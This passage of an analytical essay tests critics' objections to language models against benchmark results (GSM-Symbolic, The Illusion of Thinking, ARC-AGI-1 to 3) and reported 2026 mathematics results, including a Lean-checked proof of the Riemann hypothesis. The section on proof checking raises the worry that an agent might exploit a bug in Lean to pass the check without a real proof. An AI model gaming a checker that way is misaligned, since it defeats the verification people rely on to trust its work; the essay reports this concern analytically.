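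The mistake happened because gradient descent doesn't change a weight whose input is 0. The last input was always 0 in training, so its weights never changed, and the network learned to output 0 as the last digit whatever the other digits were. Training on more even numbers would not have helped. Marcus concluded that networks need built-in operations on symbols, such as a rule that applies to any x. But a network that applies the same weights to every digit, as transformers largely do, could avoid this mistake, so the experiment is evidence only about the design it tested.

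Chollet argues that training fills a language model with a huge collection of small procedures, and that a prompt retrieves one or a blend of several. *ARC-AGI-3* describes base models as limited to "memorization and interpolative retrieval". On this view, a model's success on a task depends much less on how hard people find it than on whether the training data included something similar.

Marcus therefore predicts that accuracy will fall as problems move away from the training data, even if the underlying rule stays the same, and that explicit symbols will help. Chollet predicts that a base model of any size will fail at any task new to it, even one a child could do, but he allows that a system could succeed if it works out a new procedure while solving the task. If a model that reasons at length passes a truly new test, the result would count against the strongest version of Marcus's claim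 but be consistent with Chollet's.

### New numbers, irrelevant clauses and improbable answers

The best-known test of altered problems is *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), by Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple. They took 100 school word problems from GSM8K, a standard collection that models had probably been trained on, and made 50 versions of each by changing the names and numbers. Someone who understands how to solve a problem should do about equally well on all 50 versions.

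Most models did somewhat worse on the new versions than on the originals, and their scores varied from one set of versions to another. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names. The drop was small for the best models, and less than one percentage point for GPT-4o. Different numbers can also make the arithmetic harder, so a small drop does not necessarily mean that a model had memorised the originals.

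Adding a clause that sounded relevant but changed nothing had a much larger effect. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but some models subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. On problems with such clauses, the accuracy of OpenAI's o1-preview, a reasoning model, fell by 17.5 percentage points, and that of the weakest models fell far more.

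One would expect this from a system trained to continue text, because nearly every number in a textbook problem is there to be used. It is less clear whether people would do much better, since Mirzadeh and colleagues didn't test any. A pupil who trusts the examiner to give only relevant numbers might subtract the five kiwis too.

Tom McCoy and colleagues tested a more precise prediction in *Embers of Autoregression* (2023). They reasoned that if a model learned to assign high probability to likely text, it should be more accurate when the right answer is likely text, even on a task where likelihood is irrelevant. One task was to decode a message in which every letter had moved a fixed number of places along the alphabet, which takes the same procedure whatever the message says. GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a probable sentence and 13% when it was an improbable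 string of words. It also did far better with a shift of 13 places, which people often use online to hide spoilers, than with rarer shifts.

In 2024 the same group repeated the work with o1-preview. Its accuracy at decoding ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable. Reinforcement learning had therefore made the model much better without removing the pattern. This is probably the clearest evidence that an effect of the generative objective can persist after post-training.

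All these figures describe models at least two years old. In *NeuroAI and Beyond*, a report on an August 2025 workshop, Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues (2026) still describe language models as fragile under minor changes that do not trouble people. But they offer no new measurements, and the strongest models of 2026 came out after the workshop. Apple published its templates, so it would be easy to test the claim on a current model. The clauses would need rewriting first, because current models may have been trained on the well-known kiwi example.

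### The collapse in *The Illusion of Thinking*

In June 2025 Parshin Shojaee and colleagues, also at Apple, published *The Illusion of Thinking*. They gave reasoning models four kinds of puzzle whose size they could increase step by step. In one of these, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With n discs, the shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves.

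| Discs | Moves needed |
|---|---|
| 3 | 7 |
| 5 | 31 |
| 8 | 255 |
| 10 | 1,023 |
| 13 | 8,191 |
| 20 | 1,048,575 |

On the smallest puzzles, ordinary language models did as well as or better than reasoning models. Reasoning models did better on medium ones, and both kinds failed completely beyond a certain size. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the five-disc Tower of Hanoi almost every time, but its success rate fell to zero by about ten discs. As the puzzles neared the size at which the reasoning models failed, the models began to write less reasoning, although they had not reached their output limit. Giving them the algorithm in the prompt barely helped.

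Alex Lawsen replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, which named the model Claude Opus as a co-author. Lawsen objected that large towers need more moves than a model can write in one answer, and that some models had stopped deliberately, explaining that the pattern continued. Lawsen also pointed out that the researchers had marked models wrong for failing to solve some puzzles that had no solution. In the river-crossing puzzle, pairs of people have to cross by boat under rules about who may be left with whom, which is impossible with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three.

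The second objection is right, but the first explains only part of the result. If a move takes about ten tokens to write, an answer of 64,000 tokens has room for about 6,400 moves. That is too few for 13 discs but enough for ten, where the model had already failed. Lawsen's reply also reported that models could write a short program that solves 15 discs. Lawsen later said that the reply had begun partly as a joke and contained mistakes. The program is good evidence that the models know the method, but it appears in many textbooks, so writing it is little evidence of how they handle unfamiliar problems.

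Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues corrected the experiment in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025). The models solved river crossings with more than 100 pairs when every puzzle had a solution. They still began to fail the Tower of Hanoi at around eight discs, even when they could solve it a few moves at a time and length was no longer a limit. Of the two best-known collapses, the river-crossing one therefore came from a faulty test, and the Tower of Hanoi one was at least partly real.

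The models seem to have failed because they could not carry out a long procedure without slips, which is another case of compounding errors. Later in 2025, Elliot Meyerson and colleagues showed in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* that better organisation can solve this problem. They had each call to a small model, GPT-4.1 mini, propose a single move, and chose every move by a vote among several calls. The system completed all 1,048,575 moves of the 20-disc Tower of Hanoi without an error. The prompt contained the strategy, so the model did not have to discover it.

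One comparison in the Apple paper is relevant to Marcus's and Chollet's objections. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could solve a Tower of Hanoi puzzle that takes 31 moves but failed a solvable river crossing with three pairs that takes 11. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that river crossings of that size are rare on the web, while the Tower of Hanoi is very common. If so, familiarity affected the model's success more than the number of moves did. A proper test of this requires a puzzle that is new to every model.

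### One puzzle in three versions

Chollet published the first ARC puzzles in 2019 for that reason. The ARC Prize Foundation, which he set up with Mike Knoop, now runs the tests and an annual competition. A player sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. Here is a very small puzzle of the same type, with letters for colours and dots for empty cells:

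```
Example 1           Example 2           Test

R . .     . . .     . G .     . . .     B . Y
. . B  →  . . .     . R .  →  . G .     . . .  →  ?
. . .     R . B     Y . .     Y R .     B G .
```

The coloured cells fall to the bottom and pile up. In the test, the upper B lands on the lower one, the Y drops to the bottom and the G stays in place, so the answer's bottom row is B G Y, with a B above its first cell. Real puzzles use grids of up to 30 by 30 cells and ten colours. The only prior knowledge they require is what *ARC-AGI-3* calls core knowledge, such as the idea that an object persists when it moves. Each puzzle has its own rule, so remembering the answer to one should not help with another.

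ARC-AGI-2, from March 2025, keeps the format but combines several rules. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of the series, explains that each step depends on the result of the one before. Suppose the examples also showed that a full row disappears. In the test above, the falling cells would fill the bottom row, that row would disappear, and the remaining B would drop to the floor. A solver that checked for full rows before letting the cells fall would get the wrong answer.

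ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, removes the examples. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells, has up to five keys and an undo button, and can sometimes click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. In a game based on our puzzle, the player might press a key, see everything fall, notice that a full row vanishes, and guess that the aim is to empty the grid. The first level of each game is deliberately easy, and random play sometimes solves it. Later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones, and the designers rejected any that random play could solve more than once in 10,000 attempts.

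People find most of these tasks manageable but not trivial. A puzzle takes them about 30 seconds in the first version and five minutes in the second. In a 2024 study by Solim LeGris and colleagues, participants solved about 64% of the first version's public evaluation puzzles. ARC Prize often says that people can solve 100% of ARC-AGI-3, meaning that every game is solvable. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the designers kept only the games that at least two of them finished.

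A model's score on ARC-AGI-3 measures something else again, namely how few moves it needs. For each level,

score = (human moves / model's moves)²

with a cap on the credit for beating people. The human figure is roughly the median among those who completed the level, so people who gave up don't count. A model that takes twice as many moves as that gets 25%. Later levels carry more weight, and a run ends if the model uses five times the human number of moves. A model could thus score 7.8% by finishing every level with about 3.6 times as many moves as people need, or by playing a few levels well and failing the rest.

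### Scores up to December 2026

For the first two versions, progress looked like this:

| Date | System | Test | Score | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Program search, competition winner | ARC-AGI-1 | About 20% | – |
| 2024 | The ARChitects, competition winner, using test-time training | ARC-AGI-1 | 53.5% | – |
| December 2024 | OpenAI's o3, less and more computation | ARC-AGI-1 | About 76% and 87% | – |
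| November 2025 | NVARC, competition winner | ARC-AGI-2 | 24% | $0.20 |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | ARC-AGI-2 | 37.6% | $2.20 |
| December 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro with Poetiq's software | ARC-AGI-2 | 54% | About $30 |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 with Poetiq's software | ARC-AGI-2, public puzzles | 75% | Under $8 |
| December 2026 | Fields Model, competition winner | ARC-AGI-2 | 91.25% | – |

The scores for late 2025 come from ARC Prize (2025), except the 75%, which was already well above the human average and comes from The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025). The 2026 result is from Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026), which reports that four teams passed 85%, the level ARC Prize had set for its main award. Competition entries run offline on limited hardware, so they can't call the largest commercial models.

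Chollet's prediction about base models has held up well. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that the latest ones still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026, after seven years of enormous growth in model size. Scores rose only when systems began to adapt to each puzzle, either by reasoning at length or by training further on its examples.

The second method suggests that gradient descent was not the obstacle. CompressARC, which won third prize for papers in 2025, uses gradient descent to train a randomly initialized network of only 76,000 weights on a single puzzle, with no pretraining. ARC Prize reports that it solved 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles. By December 2026, a 76-million-weight model trained from scratch had reached 35.69% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2. The combination that failed on ARC-AGI-1 was generative pretraining with no further work specific to each puzzle.

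ARC-AGI-3 initially brought scores back to almost nothing:

| Date | Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| March 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.4% | – |
| By September 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| By September 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
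| December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

A harness is the software that connects a model to a test. With ARC Prize's standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it saves. A provider adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and compresses long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the 62.7% run cost $26,098 and the 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $475 and $340 for each of the 55 games in that set. Higher reasoning effort usually lowered the cost of running Astra because the model needed fewer moves.

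In September, many people compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. Constantin (2026) explained in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* that these scores came from different set-ups, and that Astra scored 62.7% in a set-up comparable to Sol's. That is still about eight times Sol's score.

### How much of the score belongs to the model

Constantin's headline attributes the 99.9% to the harness, and there is a good case for this. Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter and reasoning effort set to none, 34 points more than with the standard harness and maximum effort. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already reported in July that keeping past reasoning and compressing the history tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score. Sol completed all six levels of one game in which no leading model had got past the first level under the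 official harness.

But if Sol's 7.8% also tripled, it would reach only about 23%. Astra scored nearly 100% with similar help, so the model must have improved too. The adapter contains no hints about the games. It lets the model keep its earlier reasoning, as a human player does without any software. That arguably makes the adapter fairer for comparing models with people, though the standard harness is fairer for comparing companies because they all get the same one.

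Software designed with the games in mind should be judged differently. Before the launch, ARC Prize tested a harness from Duke University built around a few public games. It raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but on another game the model scored 0% with or without it. Much of the intelligence behind the 97.1% score came from the harness's designers at Duke.

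ARC Prize also studied 160 earlier runs by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which both scored below 1%, according to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* lists three errors. The models saw what an action did in one place but didn't work out the general rule. They mistook the new game for one they knew from training. They could also complete a level without learning how the game worked, so the success didn't help them later. The second error is almost exactly what Chollet's theory of retrieval predicts.

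ARC Prize observed that Astra, by contrast, wrote down the mechanics of each game as logical rules and invented a compact shorthand for tracking the state of play. Marcus, who had argued for symbolic world models for years, called this "*extraordinarily* vindicating" in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026). He called the model impressive, said the key question was how robust the ability is, and denied that success on the test proves general intelligence.

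Astra's notes only partly vindicate Marcus. They support his view that symbols are useful for unfamiliar problems, but he also argued that designers would have to build symbolic operations into a network. If Astra learned to write its shorthand during training, gradient descent produced the operations he said had to be built in. Marcus reasonably complains that OpenAI has said too little about how the system works for anyone to tell whether this happened.

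### Exploring without rules or a goal

ARC-AGI-3 also bears on Sutton's objections. He wants a system to learn what its own actions lead to, and a player of ARC-AGI-3 can find out what the keys do only by pressing them. Nothing on the web describes these games, and their designers avoided letters, numbers and resemblances to existing games. Astra's results therefore count heavily against the claim that a model with generative pretraining can't learn from the consequences of its actions.

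They are weaker evidence about goals. At the launch, ARC Prize prompted the model with "Your goal is to win" without explaining what winning meant. A player has to form a hypothesis about the aim, act on it and drop it if it is wrong, which is more than following an instruction. But somebody else supplied the goal of winning, and the game confirms each success by moving on to the next level, a signal that a scientist choosing which question to study doesn't get.

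*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a competition entry that gives especially clear evidence about learning, because its whole method is public. The system never trains on the test games. Its agents try a few moves at a time and keep files of confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and reusable scripts, which remain available after the model's context fills up and restarts. It scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard with an open model on a single graphics card. A network that learns only through its context and its own notes can therefore learn to play small, unfamiliar games well.

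That doesn't refute Byrnes, who accepted that context can hold as much as one of these games requires. Most people finished or abandoned a game within about eight minutes, and everything there is to know about one would fit on a page or two. His claim is about subjects that take years to learn and whose concepts build on one another. The levels in ARC-AGI-3 build on one another a little, but a game with 200 levels would test his claim better than 200 games.

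### What a failure or a pass can show

Six months after the leading models scored under 1%, one of them reached 62.7%, so it would have been a mistake in March to conclude that language models trained by reinforcement learning can't handle unfamiliar games. A failure shows only what one system couldn't do with one set-up. To conclude that the whole method is limited, a critic also needs a reason to expect the next system built that way to fail, and that reason has to hold up when the next system is tested.

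By this standard, Chollet's claim about base models holds up well, because it came with an explanation and has remained true through several generations of models. Marcus's even-number network also came with an explanation, but it depends on how the network is wired. The claim in *The Illusion of Thinking* that reasoning collapses beyond a certain complexity holds up worst, since part of the collapse disappeared when researchers removed the impossible puzzles and another part when they reorganised the work.

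Passes need the same caution, because a company may have trained for the test. ARC Prize noticed in 2025 that Gemini 3 Deep Think, given only grids of numbers, referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta. Those are the correct ARC colours, and the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor colours, so the model must have seen a good deal of ARC data. Keeping the test puzzles secret prevents a model from memorising answers, but a company could have a model invent millions of similar puzzles, solve them, check the solutions and train on the successful reasoning. After enough of this, few secret puzzles would be new in any important way. ARC Prize thinks something like this happened with the first two versions of ARC, by accident or on purpose, but can't say how much it raised the scores.

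ARC-AGI-3 is harder to prepare for, since its private games are deliberately unlike the public ones. But a company could still generate thousands of unusual games and train a model on them. It is unknown whether Astra's preparation included anything like this.

If the leap on ARC-AGI-3 came from a large general improvement, one might expect Astra to have pulled ahead on other tests too. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gave it 61 on a broad index, the same as GPT-5.6 Sol. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports 166 against Sol's 162 on a similar index from the research group Epoch AI. These differences are tiny beside the rise from 7.8% to 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3. But few of the tests in such indexes involve exploring an unknown environment, so a real gain in that ability could leave index scores almost unchanged. Pixel Magazine's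 *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026) reports that Chollet said progress was twice as fast as he had expected and brought forward his forecast for AGI.

### Telling a repair from broader generalisation

When a model passes a test that its predecessors failed, its makers may have repaired those particular failures, or the model may have become better at new problems in general. Several kinds of evidence would help to tell these apart:

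1. Fresh alterations. If a model now gets the kiwi problem right, researchers should write new irrelevant clauses of types that nobody has published. After a repair, the published version improves much more than the new ones.
2. A change of format. A model that has learned to explore should also do well with an unfamiliar machine described in words, or a simulated laboratory with unknown chemicals. Training on grid games would help much less there.
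3. A harness whose designers haven't seen the test, used in the same form on several unrelated tests.
4. Disclosure of how many similar examples the model trained on. Chollet's definition of intelligence requires this, since it adjusts skill for experience.
5. First scores on later tests, before companies have had time to prepare.

Results on successive versions of the ARC-AGI test look bad for the models at first sight. OpenAI's o3 scored about 76% on ARC-AGI-1 but about 4% in early testing on ARC-AGI-2. Later models did well on ARC-AGI-2, but their successors scored less than 1% on ARC-AGI-3. Each time, scores fell almost to zero and then rose within a year or so, as one would expect if developers were repairing the models after each new version.

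ARC Prize looks for tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI. If designers search for whatever current models can't do, a low first score is partly a result of the search, and a system that generalised quite broadly would still do badly. It would be better to collect new tasks by a rule that doesn't depend on how models perform, such as accepting every game that eight out of ten people can finish, and to publish all the results. Chollet has said that AGI will have arrived when it becomes impossible to create tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. By that standard, the length of the search is also evidence, so it would be useful to know how many ideas the designers discard before they find one that works.

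ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027. According to Faisal, it will test whether systems can create new ideas instead of applying known ones. The most useful score would come from a model that finished training before the release and runs in a harness written for something else.

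## What systems in use have done and failed to do

Mathematicians have many open problems that nobody devised to test AI, and a model can't have memorised a solution that nobody had found. In 2026, language models solved hundreds of these problems and failed at thousands more.

### The mathematics results of 2026

In October 2025 some OpenAI researchers announced mathematical breakthroughs by GPT-5, but the model had retrieved solutions that people had already published, much as Chollet would have predicted. In May 2026 an OpenAI model produced a new result. It disproved a conjecture about a question that Paul Erdős had posed in 1946: how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart (OpenAI, 2026)? Nine points in a square grid, for example, have 12 such pairs. eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* reports the result and recalls the backlash to the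 October announcement. In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented ten more results from an internal version of Astra. Finding all ten solutions took tokens worth roughly $2,000.

The largest release came on 6 October, when OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced an unreleased model's results on 372 problems, in 722 manuscripts. The company said that a single agent had produced almost all of them from a single prompt, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026). *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the release fully solves 63% of the 372 problems and solves special cases of another 27%. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, so it made progress on about 9% and fully solved about 6%. The average result took as much computation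 as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Only 78 of the results are counterexamples, which a program can sometimes find by trying many candidates, whereas a general proof needs an argument that covers every case.

One of the October results is closely related to the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. The zeta function has zeros in a vertical strip of width 1, and their positions determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The hypothesis, from 1859, holds that all of these zeros are on the strip's centre line. Before October, nobody could rule out zeros in a band of any fixed width, however narrow, along the strip's edges. The model proved that there are none within an eighth of either edge.

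There are about 1.8 × 10²² primes below 10²⁴. Ignoring smaller factors, the October result guarantees that the standard estimate of this count is wrong by at most about 10²¹, while the full hypothesis implies a bound of about 10¹². Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University said that a human would have earned "an instant Fields Medal" for one October proof, in a New York Times story that The Straits Times also ran as *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’: Mathematics reels after new OpenAI release* (2026).

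On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the full hypothesis, which he had found with Claude. The proof is not an ordinary paper but 17 million lines of code in Lean, the language of the proof checker. In *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, Williams (2026) estimates that this is probably more Lean code than people have ever written.

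### How people checked the proofs

Lean has a small core program, the kernel, that accepts a step only if it follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. This leaves one gap for people to close, since a valid proof may establish a different theorem from the one its author claims. If the code defined the zeta function wrongly, for example, every step could be valid and the result would still not be the Riemann hypothesis. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes four checks that volunteers completed within a day:

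1. The statement of the hypothesis comes from Mathlib, the community's shared library, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it.
2. Dozens of people compiled the code and obtained the same exported proof.
3. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem Alpöge proved is exactly Mathlib's statement.
4. Several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted the exported proof.

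The fourth check matters more than it used to. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) writes that AI models became very good at finding bugs in 2026, and that some people wondered whether an agent might exploit a bug in Lean instead of writing the proof. Breitner has not seen an agent do this unless somebody asked it to. The worry is still reasonable, because training that rewards passing a check also rewards passing it dishonestly. One of the checkers used on the Riemann proof was Breitner's own, which has a formal proof of correctness.

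The October results received less scrutiny at first. When Leech and colleagues wrote, four days after the release, 42% of the results had a complete Lean certificate, and nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. OpenAI had already withdrawn three proofs, and 14 others had needed repairs, which is normal in advanced mathematics. The zeta result leaves little room for a mismatch because its formal statement is nine lines long and uses Mathlib's definition.

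The length of the Riemann proof makes it a severe test of LeCun's argument about compounding errors. If each of the 17 million lines had an independent one-in-a-million chance of a permanent error, the chance of a flawless proof would be about 1 in 24 million. But every error was repairable, because Lean rejects a faulty step during compilation and the author can then replace it.

### What the companies disclosed about training

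In its October announcement, OpenAI gave the computation used and the number of problems attempted but did not explain how it trained the model. eWeek reports that OpenAI described the system behind the May result as a general-purpose reasoning model, not one trained specifically for mathematics or designed to search through proof strategies. This is the closest OpenAI has come to explaining the training. Such a model almost certainly began with generative pretraining and then had extensive reward training, probably including problems with checkable answers. Nobody outside the companies can say how much of each kind of training it had, or whether the training included exercises close to the open problems.

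OpenAI has also published little about how the model reached its proofs. Leech and colleagues note that only ten of the October proofs come with their prompts, and that for those ten OpenAI published compressed summaries of the model's attempts instead of the full reasoning. OpenAI said that the zeta result did not come from its standard procedure, so the result may have taken far more than three hours of computation.

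### New proofs and new concepts

In September, before the largest results, Tao (2026) published a declaration by 25 Fields Medal winners in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accept that AI can solve major open problems in many fields, but they complain that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. This used to be a good proxy, because a person who solved a famous problem had nearly always found new methods that others could study and reuse. If AI systems can solve the problems without producing such methods, their success is weaker evidence of general intelligence than the same success by a person would be.

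The mathematicians who have looked at the October proofs found new methods in some of them, mostly built from known parts. Roman Sauer's favourite trick is to replace one kind of geometric object with another from a different field. He recognised it in the model's solutions to two problems that, he said, "could not be farther apart", and he called those solutions deeply creative in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026). The small language model of Abreu and colleagues got this kind of combination, applying one specialist's method to other people's problems, wrong most of the time, but current larger systems are evidently much better at it.

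The zeta paper proves a new sieve, a type of method for counting numbers such as primes, but describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. Leech and colleagues tentatively judge its originality to be slight. They also describe a proof that departed further from earlier work. It concerns whether any algorithm can tell, for every equation built from whole numbers, unknowns, additions and multiplications, whether the equation has a solution in fractions. The answer for whole-number solutions has been known to be "no" since 1970, but the problem for fractions stayed open because nobody could find a suitable way to define the whole numbers within the fractions. The model proved that the answer for fractions is also "no", using an argument that does not need such a definition. This change of strategy is more than filling in a known plan, although the proof relies on two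 other new results from the same release.

*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length a note in which Alpöge describes how the proof came about. The proof descends from Sergei Stepanov's argument for a simpler relative of the hypothesis. Stepanov counted points by finding a function that is zero many times over at each of them. A polynomial of degree 100, for instance, has at most 100 zeros, so if it has a tenfold zero at each point, there are at most ten points. Detecting repeated zeros requires differentiation, and whole numbers can't be differentiated in any obvious way. Alpöge steered the work towards combining two ideas that had succeeded together in a simplified setting. Claude then suggested imitating repeated zeros with a very long chain of theta lifts, an established construction in number theory. Alpöge says this was one of tens of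 such moments, and that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end.

These proofs are strong evidence against Sutton's joke that the novel parts of generative output are not good, because they are new and correct, and experts find at least some of them creative. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) takes for granted that all 372 October papers contain clever new ideas, and expects that mathematicians who understood them could find many uses for them. But none of these accounts describes a new concept that later mathematicians could build a field around, as they did with the idea of a group. Such concepts are rare in human work too, and people often recognise them only decades later.

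The form of the Riemann proof makes recognition even harder. Alpöge tried to produce a readable version but gave up at more than 250,000 pages, calling the result an "unreadable travesty of slop", according to Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*. Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind had already replied to the declaration by arguing that standards of understanding change. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), he cites the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof is too long for any one mathematician to absorb fully. This is a good defence of treating such proofs as mathematics, but it is less helpful for finding out whether they contain new concepts, because a person or another AI system still has to extract an idea before anyone can use it elsewhere.

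People also chose the problems. Nicholas Williams, in the same collection as Sauer, points out that mathematicians first have to think about what the good conjectures would be. The systems pursued difficult goals very effectively in 2026, but the mathematical results are no evidence that they can decide which goals are worth pursuing.

The Riemann proof doesn't refute Byrnes's claim that a frozen network can't build up a field that its training text didn't cover. Alpöge describes the proof as bringing together an astounding amount of existing mathematics, most of which Claude could have learned in training. His timeline covers only six weeks, from a related result that OpenAI announced on 6 October to the final theorem on 16 November. The proof does support the reply from Byrnes's critic that a system may go a very long way by working on unfinished problems in existing fields.

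### Where the systems fell short

The October model made no reported progress on about nine in ten of its problems. Leech and colleagues point out that OpenAI had announced a much higher success rate, 45%, earlier. Henry Wilton complained in Proofs and Prompts that the company had not explained how it selected the problems, so it is hard to tell whether the later ones were harder. Mathematicians had also failed at all of them, so failing at them is no sign that a system lacks general intelligence. Knowing what the failures have in common would be more informative. If the model failed mostly where no existing method comes close, that would support Chollet's view that such systems retrieve and blend procedures they already have, but OpenAI published too little about the model's attempts for outsiders to check.

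The explanations were weaker than the proofs. Wilton found on a quick look that the write-ups "vary wildly in quality", and OpenAI promised to improve the citations and exposition in future releases. Tao had already published a declaration criticizing companies for often announcing solutions in a rush, which leaves no time to write them up properly or cite earlier work. Haste may be part of the reason, but a program also can't check whether an explanation is clear or credits the right people in the way it can check whether a step is valid. Given Sutton's emphasis on testing, one would expect this unevenness.

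Claude also misjudged what a system like itself could do. Mowshowitz reports that it estimated a 0.05% chance of a proof of the Riemann hypothesis within a 40-day window and called any estimate above 0.5% badly miscalibrated. Its biggest mistake, as it later recognised, was failing to treat the question as a clue that somebody might already have a proof. Human forecasters were badly wrong too, so this weakness is not unique to language models.

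### House cats and teenage drivers

LeCun often says that the best AI systems are less intelligent than a house cat, which has a model of the physical world, a lasting memory and some ability to plan. He also compares them with a teenager learning to drive. Both comparisons are meant to show that systems that pass exams most people would fail still can't do what an animal or a teenager learns easily.

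Wilson's reply to LeCun appeals to problems that people can solve on paper. The Riemann hypothesis is a very good example, since a cat's understanding of how objects fall would not have helped. Whether this answers LeCun depends on the definition of general intelligence. The definition by Hendrycks and colleagues has no component for controlling a body, so a system could score full marks without that ability. Under a definition that covers everything people can do, LeCun's objection would still hold, however many theorems a system proved. The reply does refute the stronger claim that a system must understand the physical world as animals do before it can reason well about anything.

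LeCun's example of a teenager who learns to drive in 20 hours is about how much practice a system needs, so a robot's success rate alone would not answer it. A robot that learned a physical job from 20 hours of experience would rebut his objection, but one that needed millions of examples would support it, even if it never failed.

### Crediting the parts of a system

Each of these systems combines generative pretraining with later training by reward, and many add tools, written notes, checkers or human guidance. A system's success at a task refutes the claim that nothing built on a generative model can do it, but does not show whether pretraining alone would suffice. Critics can overstate this distinction. Sutton exempts systems that evaluate their own output, and if checking one's reasoning in writing counts as evaluation, the exemption covers nearly every model now used for research. The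 objection would then hold for base models but not apply to the systems companies build.

OpenAI seems to have used the proof checker Lean to confirm many of its model's proofs rather than to guide the search for them. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reports that, for the August results, the model found the arguments first, people prepared the manuscripts with its help, and the model then translated the arguments into Lean. Most of the October results had no complete certificate on release. Checkers may still have shaped the model during training. Either the model was fairly good at telling sound arguments from faulty ones, or OpenAI's staff and software discarded many bad ones, and the announcement doesn't establish which.

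Human steering is easier to assess. Alpöge gave Claude a lot of direction on the Riemann proof, and it is uncertain how far Claude would have got without him. But his direction can't explain hundreds of results from single prompts.

With these qualifications, the objections compare with events as follows:

| Objection | What it led one to expect | What happened | What besides pretraining may explain the successes |
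|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation can't discover | Output that is good or new, but not both | New, correct proofs of open problems, mostly built from known methods | Reward training, checking, selection by people |
| No goals | Little sustained pursuit of an end | Very effective pursuit of goals that people had set | Reward training, prompts |
| Errors compound | Failure on very long work | A valid proof of 17 million lines | Lean, revision |
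| Poor generalisation | Failure away from the training data | Success on hundreds of unsolved problems in well-documented fields; no reported progress on thousands of others | Written reasoning, unknown training exercises |
| Frozen weights | No growing expertise on the job | Fast progress within established mathematics; no test of building a new field | Notes, published results, human partners |

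Others besides the critics expected slower progress. Mowshowitz quotes Yudkowsky as saying that, one week before the announcement, forecasters still expected a proof of the Riemann hypothesis around 2035. Yudkowsky explains the success by saying that the methods should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test". He agrees with Sutton that what matters is having a test, but draws the opposite conclusion about how far such systems can go. The uneven quality of the October write-ups is consistent with his explanation.

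A company would have to remove one ingredient at a time to measure how much each contributed. It could give the October problems to the base model, with the same checks on its answers and a very large number of attempts. The pass@k experiments suggest that a base model might find many of the solutions that reward training makes common, but the attempts could cost too much to be practical. Leech and colleagues put the cost of an average October result very roughly at $100 to $1,000. If the base model needed ten million attempts at $100 each to find one proof, the proof would cost a billion dollars. If reward training cut the number of attempts to ten, it would be the reason the theorem could be proved in practice.

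## Expert opinion, rival programmes and conflicts between the objections

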